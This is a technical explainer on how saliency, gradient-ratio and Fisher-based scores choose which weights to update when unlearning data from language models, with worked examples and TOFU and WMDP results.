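# Saliency and attribution masks for choosing which weights to update in language model unlearning

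## What it means to unlearn through a parameter mask

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of particular training examples from a trained model while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Interest in unlearning for large language models comes from privacy law, copyright, and the worry that a model could help someone build a weapon. In principle, the best remedy is to retrain the model without the unwanted data, but this is far too expensive for a large language model, so practical methods fine-tune the existing model instead.

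Some of these methods score each weight, or group of weights, by how much it matters to the unwanted material, then update only the highest-scoring ones and freeze the rest. The parameter mask is a list of zeros and ones that records which weights may change. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a gradient-based mask for unlearning in image models. *WAGLE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced one for language models, using a score that also accounts for the knowledge worth keeping.

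### The objective and three forget losses

An unlearning run starts from two collections of text. The forget set holds the examples whose influence should go, and the retain set holds examples on which behaviour should stay the same. Jia and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(D_f;\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(D_r;\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has forgotten. The retain loss $\ell_r$ is usually the ordinary training loss, low when the model still predicts the retain set well. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts against the first. At $\lambda = 0$ nothing in the objective protects the rest of the model, and its general usefulness tends to collapse.

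A larger $\lambda$ is a more cautious setting, but it can also improve forgetting. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, varied the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 5 and found that forgetting improved up to a weight of about 2, then got worse. They conjecture that the retain term preserves sentence structure, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, much as a model that never saw the data would.

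Retain losses look much alike across methods, and most of the variety lies in the forget loss. Gradient difference flips the sign of the training loss on the forget set. In the form that Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, give, the whole objective is

$$L_{\text{diff}} = -L(D_f,\theta) + L(D_r,\theta)$$

with $L$ the average negative log-probability of the correct answer. Training then climbs the loss on the forget set (gradient ascent) and descends it on the retain set. The trouble is that the climb has no top. Once the model gives the old answer almost no probability, the gradient does not shrink, and each step keeps pushing about as hard as the last. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simple logistic model that its distance from the starting point grows linearly with the number of steps. In their language-model experiments, gradient ascent soon produced gibberish, and adding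 a retain loss did not prevent the decline.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) is their repair. It borrows from direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. NPO drops the preferred response and treats every forget example as a rejected one:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

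Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the current model gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The ratio $r$ is thus the share of its original probability that the answer still has. This loss has a floor. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied, example by example, by

$$W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

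At the start of training $W$ equals 1, so the first NPO step points the same way as gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has fallen to a tenth of its original probability gets a weight of about 0.18, and one that has fallen to a hundredth gets about 0.02. Examples the model has already forgotten therefore contribute little to the update. In the logistic model, the parameters' distance from their starting values grows only logarithmically under NPO. As $\beta$ goes to 0, this down-weighting disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

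Refusal-based preference optimization takes a different route and teaches a replacement answer. Maini and colleagues pair each forget question with one of a hundred variants of "I do not know the answer" and minimise

$$L_{\text{idk}} = L(D_r,\theta) + L(D_f^{\text{idk}},\theta)$$

Despite its name, this method is ordinary training on new answers. The original preference loss proved unstable when tried. Training doesn't diverge here, because it minimizes both loss terms. However, models trained this way tend to refuse questions, and Zhang and colleagues saw them answer "I don't know" even to commonsense ones. A refusal is also weak evidence of forgetting, because a model can learn to decline a question while the answer stays in its weights.

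### The masked model

A mask $m$ has one entry per weight, 1 for a weight that may change and 0 for a weight that may not. Write $\theta_o$ for the original weights. The masked model is

$$m\odot\theta + (1-m)\odot\theta_o$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Jia and colleagues put this expression in place of $\theta$ in both the forget loss and the retain loss and leave the objective otherwise untouched. Suppose a model had three weights, 0.5, −1.2 and 0.3, and the mask were (1, 0, 1). Unlearning might end at 0.1, −1.2 and 0.7. The middle weight has not moved, but it still takes part in every prediction, and the loss still depends on it. The mask deletes nothing. Once training ends nobody needs it, since the finished model has the same shape and the same number of weights as before.

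In code, a parameter mask is a filter on the update. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, write each step as $\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k P u_k$, where $u_k$ is the optimizer's proposed direction, $\eta_k$ is the step size, and $P$ sets the frozen coordinates of $u_k$ to zero. The filter should be applied to the optimizer's step. Filtering only the raw gradient is not always enough, because an optimizer with weight decay, such as AdamW, can shrink a weight slightly even when its gradient is zero.

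A mask over scattered weights saves almost no time. In Jia and colleagues' runs, gradient difference took 30.2 minutes with a full update (every weight free to change) and 30.3 minutes with their mask, plus about 4 minutes to compute the mask.

Pruning and masking are easy to confuse because both begin by ranking weights, but pruning sets the low-ranked weights to zero, while masking keeps them at their original values. Pruning therefore changes the model's behaviour at once and leaves a sparse network. Fan and colleagues give two reasons for avoiding it in unlearning: a good sparse pattern is hard to find, and the sparse model often performs worse. Jia and colleagues add to the confusion by using pruning scores to create some of their comparison masks, although they do not set the low-ranked weights to zero in those runs. Their paper also uses "sparsity" for the frozen fraction in the text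 and for the updated fraction in a caption. "Update share", meaning the fraction of weights the mask allows to change, avoids this ambiguity.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the update in another way. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to $W$ to give $W + BA$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, yet their product can alter all 16.8 million entries. A mask with an update share of 1% lets about 168,000 entries change independently and keeps the rest fixed. Because LoRA limits the form of the change and a mask limits its location, a method can use both by scoring LoRA modules and training only those with the best scores.

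### Weights, neurons, modules, layers

The smallest unit a mask can select is a single weight, which is what Jia and colleagues use. Larger units are parts of the model's architecture. Current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. A mask can select modules, which are weight matrices or blocks inside a layer, such as the matrix that produces attention's output. It can also select whole layers. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) computed their unlearning loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it. They did not score individual weights, and freezing whole layers saved memory.

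Neurons lie between weights and modules, and much of the theory of where models keep facts concerns them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the MLP, leaving out bias terms, as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(x\cdot k_i)$$

Neuron $i$ compares the input $x$ with its key $k_i$, passes the result through a nonlinear function $f$ to get an activation $a_i$, and adds its value vector $v_i$, scaled by $a_i$, to the layer's output. The value vector consists of the neuron's output weights. Qian and colleagues select the same vector, which they call an input column of the MLP's down-projection matrix.

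There is partial evidence that these units mean something. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed human annotators the 25 text fragments that activated each key most. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. The value vectors were harder to interpret. When the researchers converted each one into a prediction of the next word, it almost never matched the word that followed the text that activated the neuron most in the lower layers, and matched it up to 3.5% of the time in the upper ones. The upper-layer rate is far above chance (0.0004%) but far below what we would expect if each neuron stored a separate fact. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it, so the output usually combined the predictions of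 several neurons.

### Two hopes

People use masks in the hope that updating fewer weights should do less damage to unrelated knowledge and abilities, but this argument has two weaknesses. Freezing a weight in layer 20 does not preserve its effect, since a change in layer 5 alters the input it receives. And if one input uses hundreds of neurons per layer, the neurons behind a forgotten fact probably serve many retained facts too.

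Researchers also hope that a mask will make removal more complete. An unrestricted update may lower the forget loss while leaving the fact in place. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work by Hong and colleagues, in which existing methods mostly changed how a model retrieves knowledge and left the value vectors that hold it largely unchanged. Updating the weights that store the fact might erase the fact itself. This works only if the fact sits in a fairly small set of weights, the score identifies them, and changing them under the chosen loss removes the fact rather than disguising it. Qian and colleagues separate the last two conditions, treating where a model stores something as a descriptive question and where to intervene as a question about outcomes.

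The two hopes also conflict, because a smaller mask protects more of the model but is more likely to miss part of what should be removed. Both are best treated as hypotheses. Lee and colleagues criticize earlier work for designing ever better ways to pick parameters while assuming, without verification, that picking them well improves unlearning.

### TOFU and WMDP

Most of the evidence comes from two benchmarks. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, has 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 fictitious authors generated with GPT-4. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all the pairs, then try to remove what it learned about 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the base model should contain no information about them, and it is practical to train a true reference model by fine-tuning the same base model on only the retained authors.

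Maini and colleagues use that reference model to define forget quality. For each forget question they compute a truth ratio, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right answer, adjusted for length. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the distribution of these ratios in the unlearned model with that in the reference model, so a high value means the test found no clear difference between them. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores on retained authors, real authors and world facts, so a single very low score lowers it sharply. Jia and colleagues also report a "forget quality", but it is not comparable with this one because it is one minus a p-value and compares the unlearned model's ratios on the forget set with its ratios on the retain set.

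The choice of forget loss moves TOFU results a great deal before any mask enters. These are Jia and colleagues' averages for full updates on the 10% task, where higher is better in both columns:

| Forget loss | Unlearning efficacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| NPO | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| Refusal-based | 0.72 | 0.89 |

A comparison between two masks therefore says little unless both runs use the same loss.

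WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests knowledge that a model picked up in pretraining. It has 3,668 four-choice questions. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning through prompts, counts 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. No one can retrain a large model without the hazardous data, so there is no reference model, and success means accuracy near the 25% that guessing would give. Utility is measured with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects. The forget set is plain text such as biology papers, with no questions to refuse, so Jia and colleagues leave the refusal-based loss out of their WMDP runs.

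The average MMLU score can hide damage to knowledge close to the target. Li and colleagues' unlearning method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its MMLU average fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Within MMLU, though, scores on virology and computer security fell steeply. TOFU has a different weakness for studying masks. Models learn its facts in a short fine-tuning run, and these facts may not be stored in the weights the way pretraining knowledge is.

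### The decisions in order

Anyone who unlearns through a mask must first choose a unit, which determines what can be ranked. They then choose a score, which may be based only on the forget set or may also penalise weights that are important for the retain set. Next they set the mask's size, whose effect depends on the unit. In the standard layout that Geva and colleagues describe, value vectors make up about a third of a layer's weights, so selecting 10% of them updates only about 3% of the layer. They must also decide when to compute the mask and whether to revise it. Jia and colleagues compute it once, before unlearning begins, whereas Qian and colleagues pause after 160 of 200 steps and, if a short trial looks promising, test whether to swap up to a tenth of the selected units. Finally, they compare the result with a full update and a random mask of the same size, test knowledge close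 to the forget set, and try to recover the forgotten material.

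## Scoring individual weights

A weight-level score has to rank billions of numbers, so it must be cheap. In practice this limits it to three ingredients: the weight's current value $\theta_i$, the gradient of the forget loss $g_{f,i}$, and the gradient of the retain loss $g_{r,i}$. A gradient here is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Scores differ in which of the three they use and how they combine them, and the same weight can come first under one score and last under another. Four invented weights make this easy to see:

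| Weight | Value | Forget gradient | Retain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| C | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

A is large, but neither loss depends on it much. B is close to zero, but the forget loss is very sensitive to it. Both losses depend on C, but only the forget loss depends on D. If the mask can include only two weights and the aim is to forget without damaging anything else, B and D seem like the natural choices.

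### The forget gradient alone

SalUn uses the least information. Fan and colleagues select every weight whose absolute forget gradient, measured in the original model, reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$m_i = 1 \;\text{ if }\; |g_{f,i}| \ge \tau, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

By default $\tau$ is the median, so half the weights may change. The paper refers to the median of the gradient vector, but this must mean the median of the absolute values, because signed gradients have a median near zero and a threshold that low would let almost every weight change. In the example, the median is 0.35 and the mask selects B and C.

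Plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ moves weight $i$ by $-\eta g_{f,i}$, which lowers the forget loss by about $\eta g_{f,i}^2$. Adam-family optimizers rescale the gradient so that every weight's first step has about the same length, which makes the drop about $\eta|g_{f,i}|$. Both drops grow with $|g_{f,i}|$, so the weights SalUn picks are those whose first update lowers the forget loss most. This argument covers only the first step, but the mask stays fixed for the whole run.

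The score can come from a different loss than the one used for unlearning. Fan and colleagues score weights with the ordinary training loss on the forget set, then unlearn by training on random labels. In a language model, gradient ascent and NPO give the same SalUn mask if both average over tokens in the same way, because their gradients are equal at the start of training. The refusal-based loss gives a different mask because its gradient is large at weights that make "I do not know" more likely, which may not be the weights that produce the old answer.

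Averaging gradients over the forget set can hide a weight that matters. If one example pushes a weight up and another pushes it down by the same amount, their average gradient is zero and the weight looks irrelevant.

A single threshold for the whole model raises another problem, since gradients can be larger in one layer than in another for reasons unrelated to the forget set. In *Disentangling Biased Knowledge from Reasoning in Large Language Models via Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) give each layer its own threshold, $\mu_l + k\sigma_l$, where $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ are the mean and standard deviation of the absolute gradients in layer $l$, and the user sets $k$. To remove social biases, they take the gradients from a "shadow" copy of the model fine-tuned on biased answers. They then apply a computed correction to the weights the mask selects, instead of training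 those weights.

They also flip a small random fraction of the mask's entries, hoping to avoid overfitting to particular biased patterns. When the mask is small, flipping can add more weights than the threshold selected. For example, if the threshold selects 2% of a layer's weights and the procedure flips 5% of all entries, flipping removes 5% of the selected weights but adds 5% of the other 98%. The final mask then covers 6.8% of the layer, and nearly three quarters of the weights in it were chosen at random.

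### Weight times gradient

SNIP comes from pruning. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, wanted to prune a network once, before training it, and needed a way to tell which connections mattered. The derivation, which *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) sets out in an appendix, attaches a switch $c_i$ to each weight, so that the network uses $c_i\theta_i$. Every switch starts at 1, and turning one to 0 deletes the weight. By the chain rule,

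$$\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c_i}\right| = |\theta_i\, g_i|$$

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight disappeared.

When the forget loss replaces the training loss, the four weights score 0.010, 0.009, 0.12 and 0.06. The mask now selects C and D. B falls from first place to last because its value is only 0.01, so deleting it changes little even when the loss is steep.

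Masked unlearning updates weights instead of deleting them. It might move B from 0.01 to 0.11, and with a gradient of 0.9 that would change the forget loss by about 0.09, ten times the effect of deleting B. SNIP's score suits unlearning only if weights move roughly in proportion to their size. Ordinary optimizers don't move weights this way, so the score undervalues small weights with large gradients.

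### Adding the retain loss

Unlike SalUn and SNIP, WAGLE takes the retain set into account. Jia and colleagues imagine changing one weight slightly, letting the model readjust so that it still performs well on the retain set, and then measuring how much the forget loss has changed.

Let $\epsilon$ be a list of multipliers, one per weight, all equal to 1 at the start. The score comes from a two-level problem:

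$$\text{evaluate } \ell_f(\epsilon\odot\theta^*(\epsilon)) - \ell_f(\theta^*(\mathbf 1)) \quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \ell_r(\epsilon\odot\theta)$$

The upper level measures the effect on forgetting, and the lower level is the readjustment. The derivation assumes that the original model already minimizes the retain loss, so $\theta^*(\mathbf 1)=\theta_o$.

The first step is a first-order expansion. For a small change in the multipliers, the forget loss changes by the forget gradient times the change in the effective weights $\epsilon\odot\theta^*(\epsilon)$. By the product rule, the change in the effective weights has two parts:

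$$\frac{d[\epsilon\odot\theta^*(\epsilon)]}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=\mathbf 1} = \text{diag}(\theta_o) + \frac{d\theta^*(\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=\mathbf 1}$$

The first part is the direct effect of rescaling a weight. The second is the readjustment, and it needs more work.

At the minimum of the retain loss the gradient is zero, and it stays zero as the multipliers change, because the model keeps readjusting. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

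$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla^2_{\epsilon\theta}\ell_r\,\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}\ell_r\big]^{-1}$$

The matrix in brackets is the Hessian, which holds the second derivatives of the retain loss and so describes its curvature. For a model with 7 billion weights it would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries, and nobody can compute it, let alone invert it. Jia and colleagues replace it with $\gamma I$, which amounts to assuming that the retain loss curves equally along every weight and that no two weights interact. They also simplify the mixed derivative $\nabla^2_{\epsilon\theta}\ell_r$ to the retain gradient itself, placed on a diagonal. The readjustment becomes

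$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon} \approx -\frac{1}{\gamma}\,\text{diag}(g_r)$$

The last step changes one multiplier at a time, from 1 to $1+\mu$. Inserting this into the expansion gives

$$S_i = \mu\Big(\theta_i - \frac{g_{r,i}}{\gamma}\Big)g_{f,i} - \frac{\mu^2}{\gamma}\,g_{r,i}\,g_{f,i}$$

Because $\mu$ is small, the term in $\mu^2$ can go. The remaining factor $\mu$ is the same for every weight and does not affect the ranking, which leaves

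$$S_i = \theta_i\, g_{f,i} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\, g_{r,i}\, g_{f,i}$$

The first term is SNIP's product with its sign kept, and the second accounts for the retain set. Jia and colleagues rank the weights by the magnitude of $S_i$ and put the highest-ranked ones in the mask.

Their appendix states the Hessian assumption as $\frac{1}{\gamma}I$, whereas the main text has $\gamma I$. They almost certainly meant $\gamma I$, because the appendix's next formula carries $1/\gamma$, as does the main text. Someone who implemented the score from the appendix's assumption would have $\gamma$ in place of $1/\gamma$ in the second term, and a very small $\gamma$ would then leave the retain set with almost no effect on the score.

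### What gamma does to the ranking

The size of $\gamma$ decides which of the two terms counts. The four weights again, at two of the values that Jia and colleagues use:

| Weight | Value × forget gradient | Retain × forget gradient | Score at γ = 10⁴ | Score at γ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.010 | 0.0002 | 0.010 | −200 |
| B | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.009 | −18,000 |
| C | 0.12 | −0.2 | 0.12 | 200,000 |
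| D | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

With the large value of $\gamma$, the second term vanishes and the ranking matches SNIP's, so the mask selects C and D. With the tiny value, the first term vanishes and the mask selects C and B. D then ranks last, even though unlearning could change it without harming performance on the retain set. D drops out of the top two when $\gamma$ falls below about 0.26 and ranks last below about 0.003.

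This follows from the formula, but Jia and colleagues don't report it. When $\gamma$ is tiny, the score is in effect $|g_{r,i}\,g_{f,i}|$, which is large for weights that matter to both sets. Taking the magnitude also discards useful information in the sign. B's two gradients have the same sign, so a step that lowers the forget loss also slightly lowers the retain loss. C's gradients have opposite signs, so any step that lowers the forget loss raises the retain loss, yet C ranks first. Ranking the signed scores from highest to lowest would select C and D instead, so the result depends on ranking by magnitude, as the paper's text specifies.

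Real gradients are far smaller than those in the example, but a rough estimate suggests that the retain term still dominates at $\gamma=10^{-6}$. Suppose the retain gradient of a 7-billion-weight model has a total length of 1. A typical entry is then about $1.2\times10^{-5}$, and dividing by $\gamma$ gives about 12. If a typical weight is around 0.02, the retain term is about 600 times larger than the weight. At $\gamma=10^4$, the retain term would be about $10^{-9}$, which is negligible.

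Jia and colleagues set $\gamma$ to $10^{-6}$ for TOFU and WMDP, to $10^4$ for removing the Harry Potter books, and to $10^6$ for reducing toxic output. If the gradients were anywhere near the sizes just assumed, WAGLE ranked weights by the product of the two gradients on TOFU and WMDP, and by SNIP applied to the forget loss on the other two tasks, where the retain set had almost no effect on the mask.

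They justify such different values by treating $\gamma$ as a stand-in for curvature. Some optimizers estimate curvature from products of gradients, so the size of the retain gradient can roughly guide the choice of $\gamma$. TOFU's retain set comes from the model's training data, so the model should be near a minimum of the retain loss, with small gradients and hence a small $\gamma$. For the Harry Potter task, the retain set is general web text that represents the training data less well, so they argue for a larger value.

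That reasoning is loose, because a small average gradient is weak evidence of low curvature. At the bottom of a steep valley in the loss, the gradient is zero but the curvature is high. The argument also doesn't clearly group WMDP with TOFU, since WMDP's retain set is text unrelated to the hazardous material, not a sample of the model's training data. Jia and colleagues list the lack of a precise curvature estimate as a limitation.

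They did vary $\gamma$ in unlearning runs with the refusal-based loss. On TOFU, forgetting improved as $\gamma$ shrank relative to the size of the retain gradient, while on Harry Potter large values worked best. But the comparison covers only how well the model forgot, so it would not show the loss of utility that should follow if a tiny $\gamma$ selects weights that matter to both sets.

The consequence may also be milder on TOFU than the four weights suggest. TOFU's forget and retain sets are the same kind of text about the same kind of invented author, so a weight with a large gradient on one probably has a large gradient on the other. If the two gradients were exactly proportional, the product would rank weights just as SalUn does. Jia and colleagues also let most of the weights change, so the ranking matters in their runs only for choosing which weights to leave unchanged. Those would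 be the ones with a very small gradient on at least one of the two sets, including any like D.

### How much the derivation supports

WAGLE's formula does not strictly follow from the two-level problem. Its simplified mixed derivative comes from *Advancing Model Pruning via Bi-level Optimization* (2022), in which Zhang, Yao and colleagues choose which weights of an image classifier to prune. They add a penalty, $\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, to the lower-level problem to discourage large weights, set its strength $\gamma$ to 1, and assume that the loss itself has no curvature. The mixed derivative then reduces exactly to the gradient, so their formula is consistent with their assumptions.

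Jia and colleagues drop the penalty and let $\gamma$ stand for the curvature. They then assume the curvature is $\gamma$ when inverting the Hessian but zero when simplifying the mixed derivative. Using $\gamma$ in both steps adds $\gamma\theta_i$ to the mixed derivative and therefore $-\theta_i$ to the readjustment, which cancels the direct effect. Only $-\frac{1}{\gamma}g_{r,i}g_{f,i}$ remains, so the SNIP term in WAGLE results from this inconsistency.

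The cancellation occurs because readjusting the weights can undo a change to the multipliers. If the multiplier on a weight is doubled, readjustment can halve that weight and restore exactly the same model, since the lower-level problem allows any values for the weights. As long as the retain loss has a single minimum and no multiplier is zero, the forget loss does not change, and the exact answer to the two-level problem is zero for every weight. This matches the remaining term, which is zero because the retain gradient is zero at an exact minimum. The cancellation doesn't happen in Zhang, Yao and colleagues' version, because their penalty depends on the weights before the multiplier acts on them, so readjustment changes the penalty.

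This means the evidence for WAGLE's masks has to come from experiments, as it would for a guessed score, but it doesn't show that the masks are bad.

### Dividing by the retain gradient

If the aim is to find weights that matter to the forget set and not to the retain set, dividing one gradient by the other is a more direct route. Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, use

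$$\text{score}_i = \frac{|g_{f,i}|}{|g_{r,i}| + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the 5th percentile of the absolute retain gradients and keeps the score finite when a retain gradient is zero. In the example $\varepsilon$ comes to 0.0015. D scores 200, B 42, A 1.7 and C 0.8, so the mask takes D and B, the pair that looked natural at the outset.

The ratio ignores how large the gradients are, so it ranks A above C even though the forget loss barely depends on A. In a large model, a weight with almost no effect on either loss can rank highly if its retain gradient is even smaller than its forget gradient. The constant $\varepsilon$ only partly prevents this, since 95% of the weights have retain gradients above it. The ratio is also much less informative when the forget and retain sets are very similar. If the gradients were nearly proportional, most weights would have about the same ratio,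 and small fluctuations would decide the ranking.

Anjarlekar and Pombra criticize WAGLE for treating weights one at a time and ignoring their joint effect. Their own score does the same, since each weight's ratio depends only on that weight's two gradients.

Their full method, GRIN, adds Gaussian noise to the selected weights after scoring, then trains them with any of the usual forget losses. They reason that a model trained on both sets already has a low loss on both, so its gradients are small and unlearning starts slowly, and that the noise should help. If the gradients are that small, however, the score has a problem too, because it ranks weights by the gradient that remains after training. GRIN computes the scores before adding the noise, so the noise doesn't improve the ranking.

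They compared the scores by putting masks from each through the same unlearning procedure. On TOFU with the refusal-based loss, the ratio mask did best without noise. They measured how often the model's answers contained the key names and facts of the correct answer:

| Score | Forget-set keywords (lower is better) | Retain-set keywords (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ratio | 1.6% | 93.3% |
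| WAGLE | 3.6% | 91.3% |
| Forget gradient | 3.4% | 88.5% |

The retain column is more informative, since a model trained to refuse will mention few keywords whether or not it has forgotten them. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions with NPO, the three scoring methods gave almost the same results. Accuracy was 28.0% with the ratio and 27.4% with each of the other two, compared with 25% for guessing, and the MMLU averages were within a point of each other. Adding noise improved forgetting with the ratio mask, lowering accuracy to 26.0%, but raised accuracy to 29.0% with WAGLE's mask. The figures have no error bars, and noise changed accuracy by similar amounts in opposite directions for the two masks, so differences of a point or two are hard to interpret.

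### Squared gradients

Some methods compare squared gradients. The diagonal of the Fisher information matrix measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight, and a common estimate of it squares the gradient on each example and then averages the squares. Squaring first keeps gradients of opposite sign from cancelling. If two examples give a weight gradients of +1 and −1, the average gradient is 0, but the average squared gradient is 1. This weight would therefore score 0 under SalUn but not under a method that averages squared gradients.

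Selective synaptic dampening, which Foster and colleagues developed for image classifiers in 2023, estimates this quantity twice for each weight, once on the forget set and once on the full training data. It selects the weights whose forget-set importance exceeds their general importance by a chosen factor. It then shrinks these weights rather than training them, multiplying each by a number below 1 that is smaller the more the weight specializes in the forget set. With the method's strength setting at 1, a weight that is 20 times as important to the forget set as to the data overall would shrink to a twentieth of its value. Like SNIP's score, this has little effect on weights near zero, so shrinking B from 0.01 to 0.0005 would barely change the forget loss.

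Fisher-initialized low-rank adapters (FILA), from Cha and colleagues, use a similar ratio, between importance to the forget set and importance to the retain set, to choose the starting values of a LoRA adapter. The adapter's two thin matrices begin by representing the parts of each weight matrix that matter most to the forget set relative to the retain set. Unlearning then trains the adapter, and no weights are masked out.

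### Graded factors in place of a mask

A binary mask treats weights just above and just below the cut-off completely differently. In *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) instead give every weight a factor between 0 and 1. Their method, PerTA, builds on task arithmetic, which unlearns by subtraction. They first fine-tune $\theta_0$, the model before it learned the forget set or the retain set, on the forget set alone to get $\theta_{\text{fgt}}$. The difference $\theta_{\text{fgt}}-\theta_0$, called a task vector, is the change in the weights from learning the forget set. Subtracting it from the full model should undo that learning.

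Plain subtraction forgets too much. Cai and colleagues looked at the 30 largest entries of the subtracted vector when unlearning 1% of TOFU, and found that most of them moved the weight in a direction that raised the retain loss. Their remedy scales each entry separately:

$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \theta_{\text{full}} - W\odot(\theta_{\text{fgt}}-\theta_0), \qquad w_i = \frac{|g_{f,i}|^{p}}{|g_{f,i}|^{p} + |g_{r,i}|^{p}}$$

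(They also add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero.) With $p=1$ they call the method PerTA-grad, and with $p=2$ PerTA-fisher. The factors for the four weights are:

| Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PerTA-grad | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| PerTA-fisher | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.00 |

Squaring pushes the factors towards 0 or 1. The order is D, B, A, C in both rows, the same as under the gradient ratio, because $w_i$ depends only on that ratio. A's factor again seems too high, but this does little harm here because the factor only scales the change already in the task vector, which is small if learning the forget set barely moved A.

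The name PerTA-fisher is slightly misleading. The algorithm, as Cai and colleagues write it, computes one gradient over the whole forget set and then squares it. Positive and negative gradients from different examples cancel before the squaring, so the method loses the main advantage of a true Fisher estimate.

The graded factors did much better than plain subtraction on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter model, averaged over the 1%, 5% and 10% tasks. Forget quality here is the logarithm of the p-value that Maini and colleagues use, so 0 is ideal. Extraction strength measures how much of an answer the model can reproduce from a short opening, and a high value is good on the retain set.

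| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Extraction strength, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain subtraction | −6.17 | 0.495 | 0.207 |
| PerTA-grad | −0.69 | 0.556 | 0.376 |
| PerTA-fisher | −0.87 | 0.562 | 0.414 |
| Model trained without the forget set | 0 | 0.596 | 0.748 |

Even with the factors, the model loses nearly half of its verbatim memory of the authors it was meant to keep.

Some of PerTA's gain over plain subtraction comes just from subtracting less, rather than from knowing which weights matter. Cai and colleagues tried one constant factor for every weight, which gave reasonable results when well chosen but was very sensitive to the choice. Factors drawn at random between 0 and 1 gave highly variable results. They also tried a softmax formula, $e^{|g_f|}/(e^{|g_f|}+e^{|g_r|})$, which worked well but not as well as PerTA. In a model with a billion weights, individual gradients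 are usually far below 1, so the formula returns almost exactly one half. Gradients of 0.001 and 0, for instance, give 0.50025. The softmax version was therefore probably close to a constant factor of 0.5, so PerTA's lead over it is a fairer measure of what the per-weight information adds than its lead over plain subtraction.

It is unclear whether graded factors would also help in ordinary masked training. Fan and colleagues found that SalUn did worse on image classifiers with a soft threshold than with a binary mask. When they removed a random 10% of the training images, the average gap to a retrained model was 2.19 percentage points with the soft threshold and 1.15 with the binary mask. A fixed factor also has a less direct effect in training, because the optimizer can make up for a smaller step by taking more steps in the same direction. PerTA changes the weights once, so its factors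 fully determine how far each weight moves.

### What the scores cost

All of these scores need only first derivatives. SalUn and SNIP take one pass over the forget set to collect gradients, while WAGLE, the gradient ratio and PerTA add a pass over the retain set. Each formula then takes a few multiplications or divisions per weight.

In Jia and colleagues' tests, WAGLE's mask added 4 minutes to a 30-minute run, while a random mask or one based on weight size alone added 0.01 minutes. Anjarlekar and Pombra found the gradient ratio slightly slower to compute than WAGLE's score. Their table, which gives no units, lists 132 for the gradient ratio and 124 for WAGLE, with unlearning times of 2,000 and 2,122 respectively on the same scale. Across the two studies, computing the WAGLE or gradient ratio scores added between 6% and 14% to the time of a single run.

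Instead of the usual unlearning run, PerTA needs a fine-tuning run on the forget set to obtain the task vector, plus one gradient computation on each set. Cai and colleagues found that a fifth of the examples gave factors about as good as the full data did. As they define it, the method also needs a copy of the model from before it learned the material. Such a copy is easy to supply on TOFU, but none exists for knowledge that a model picked up throughout pretraining.

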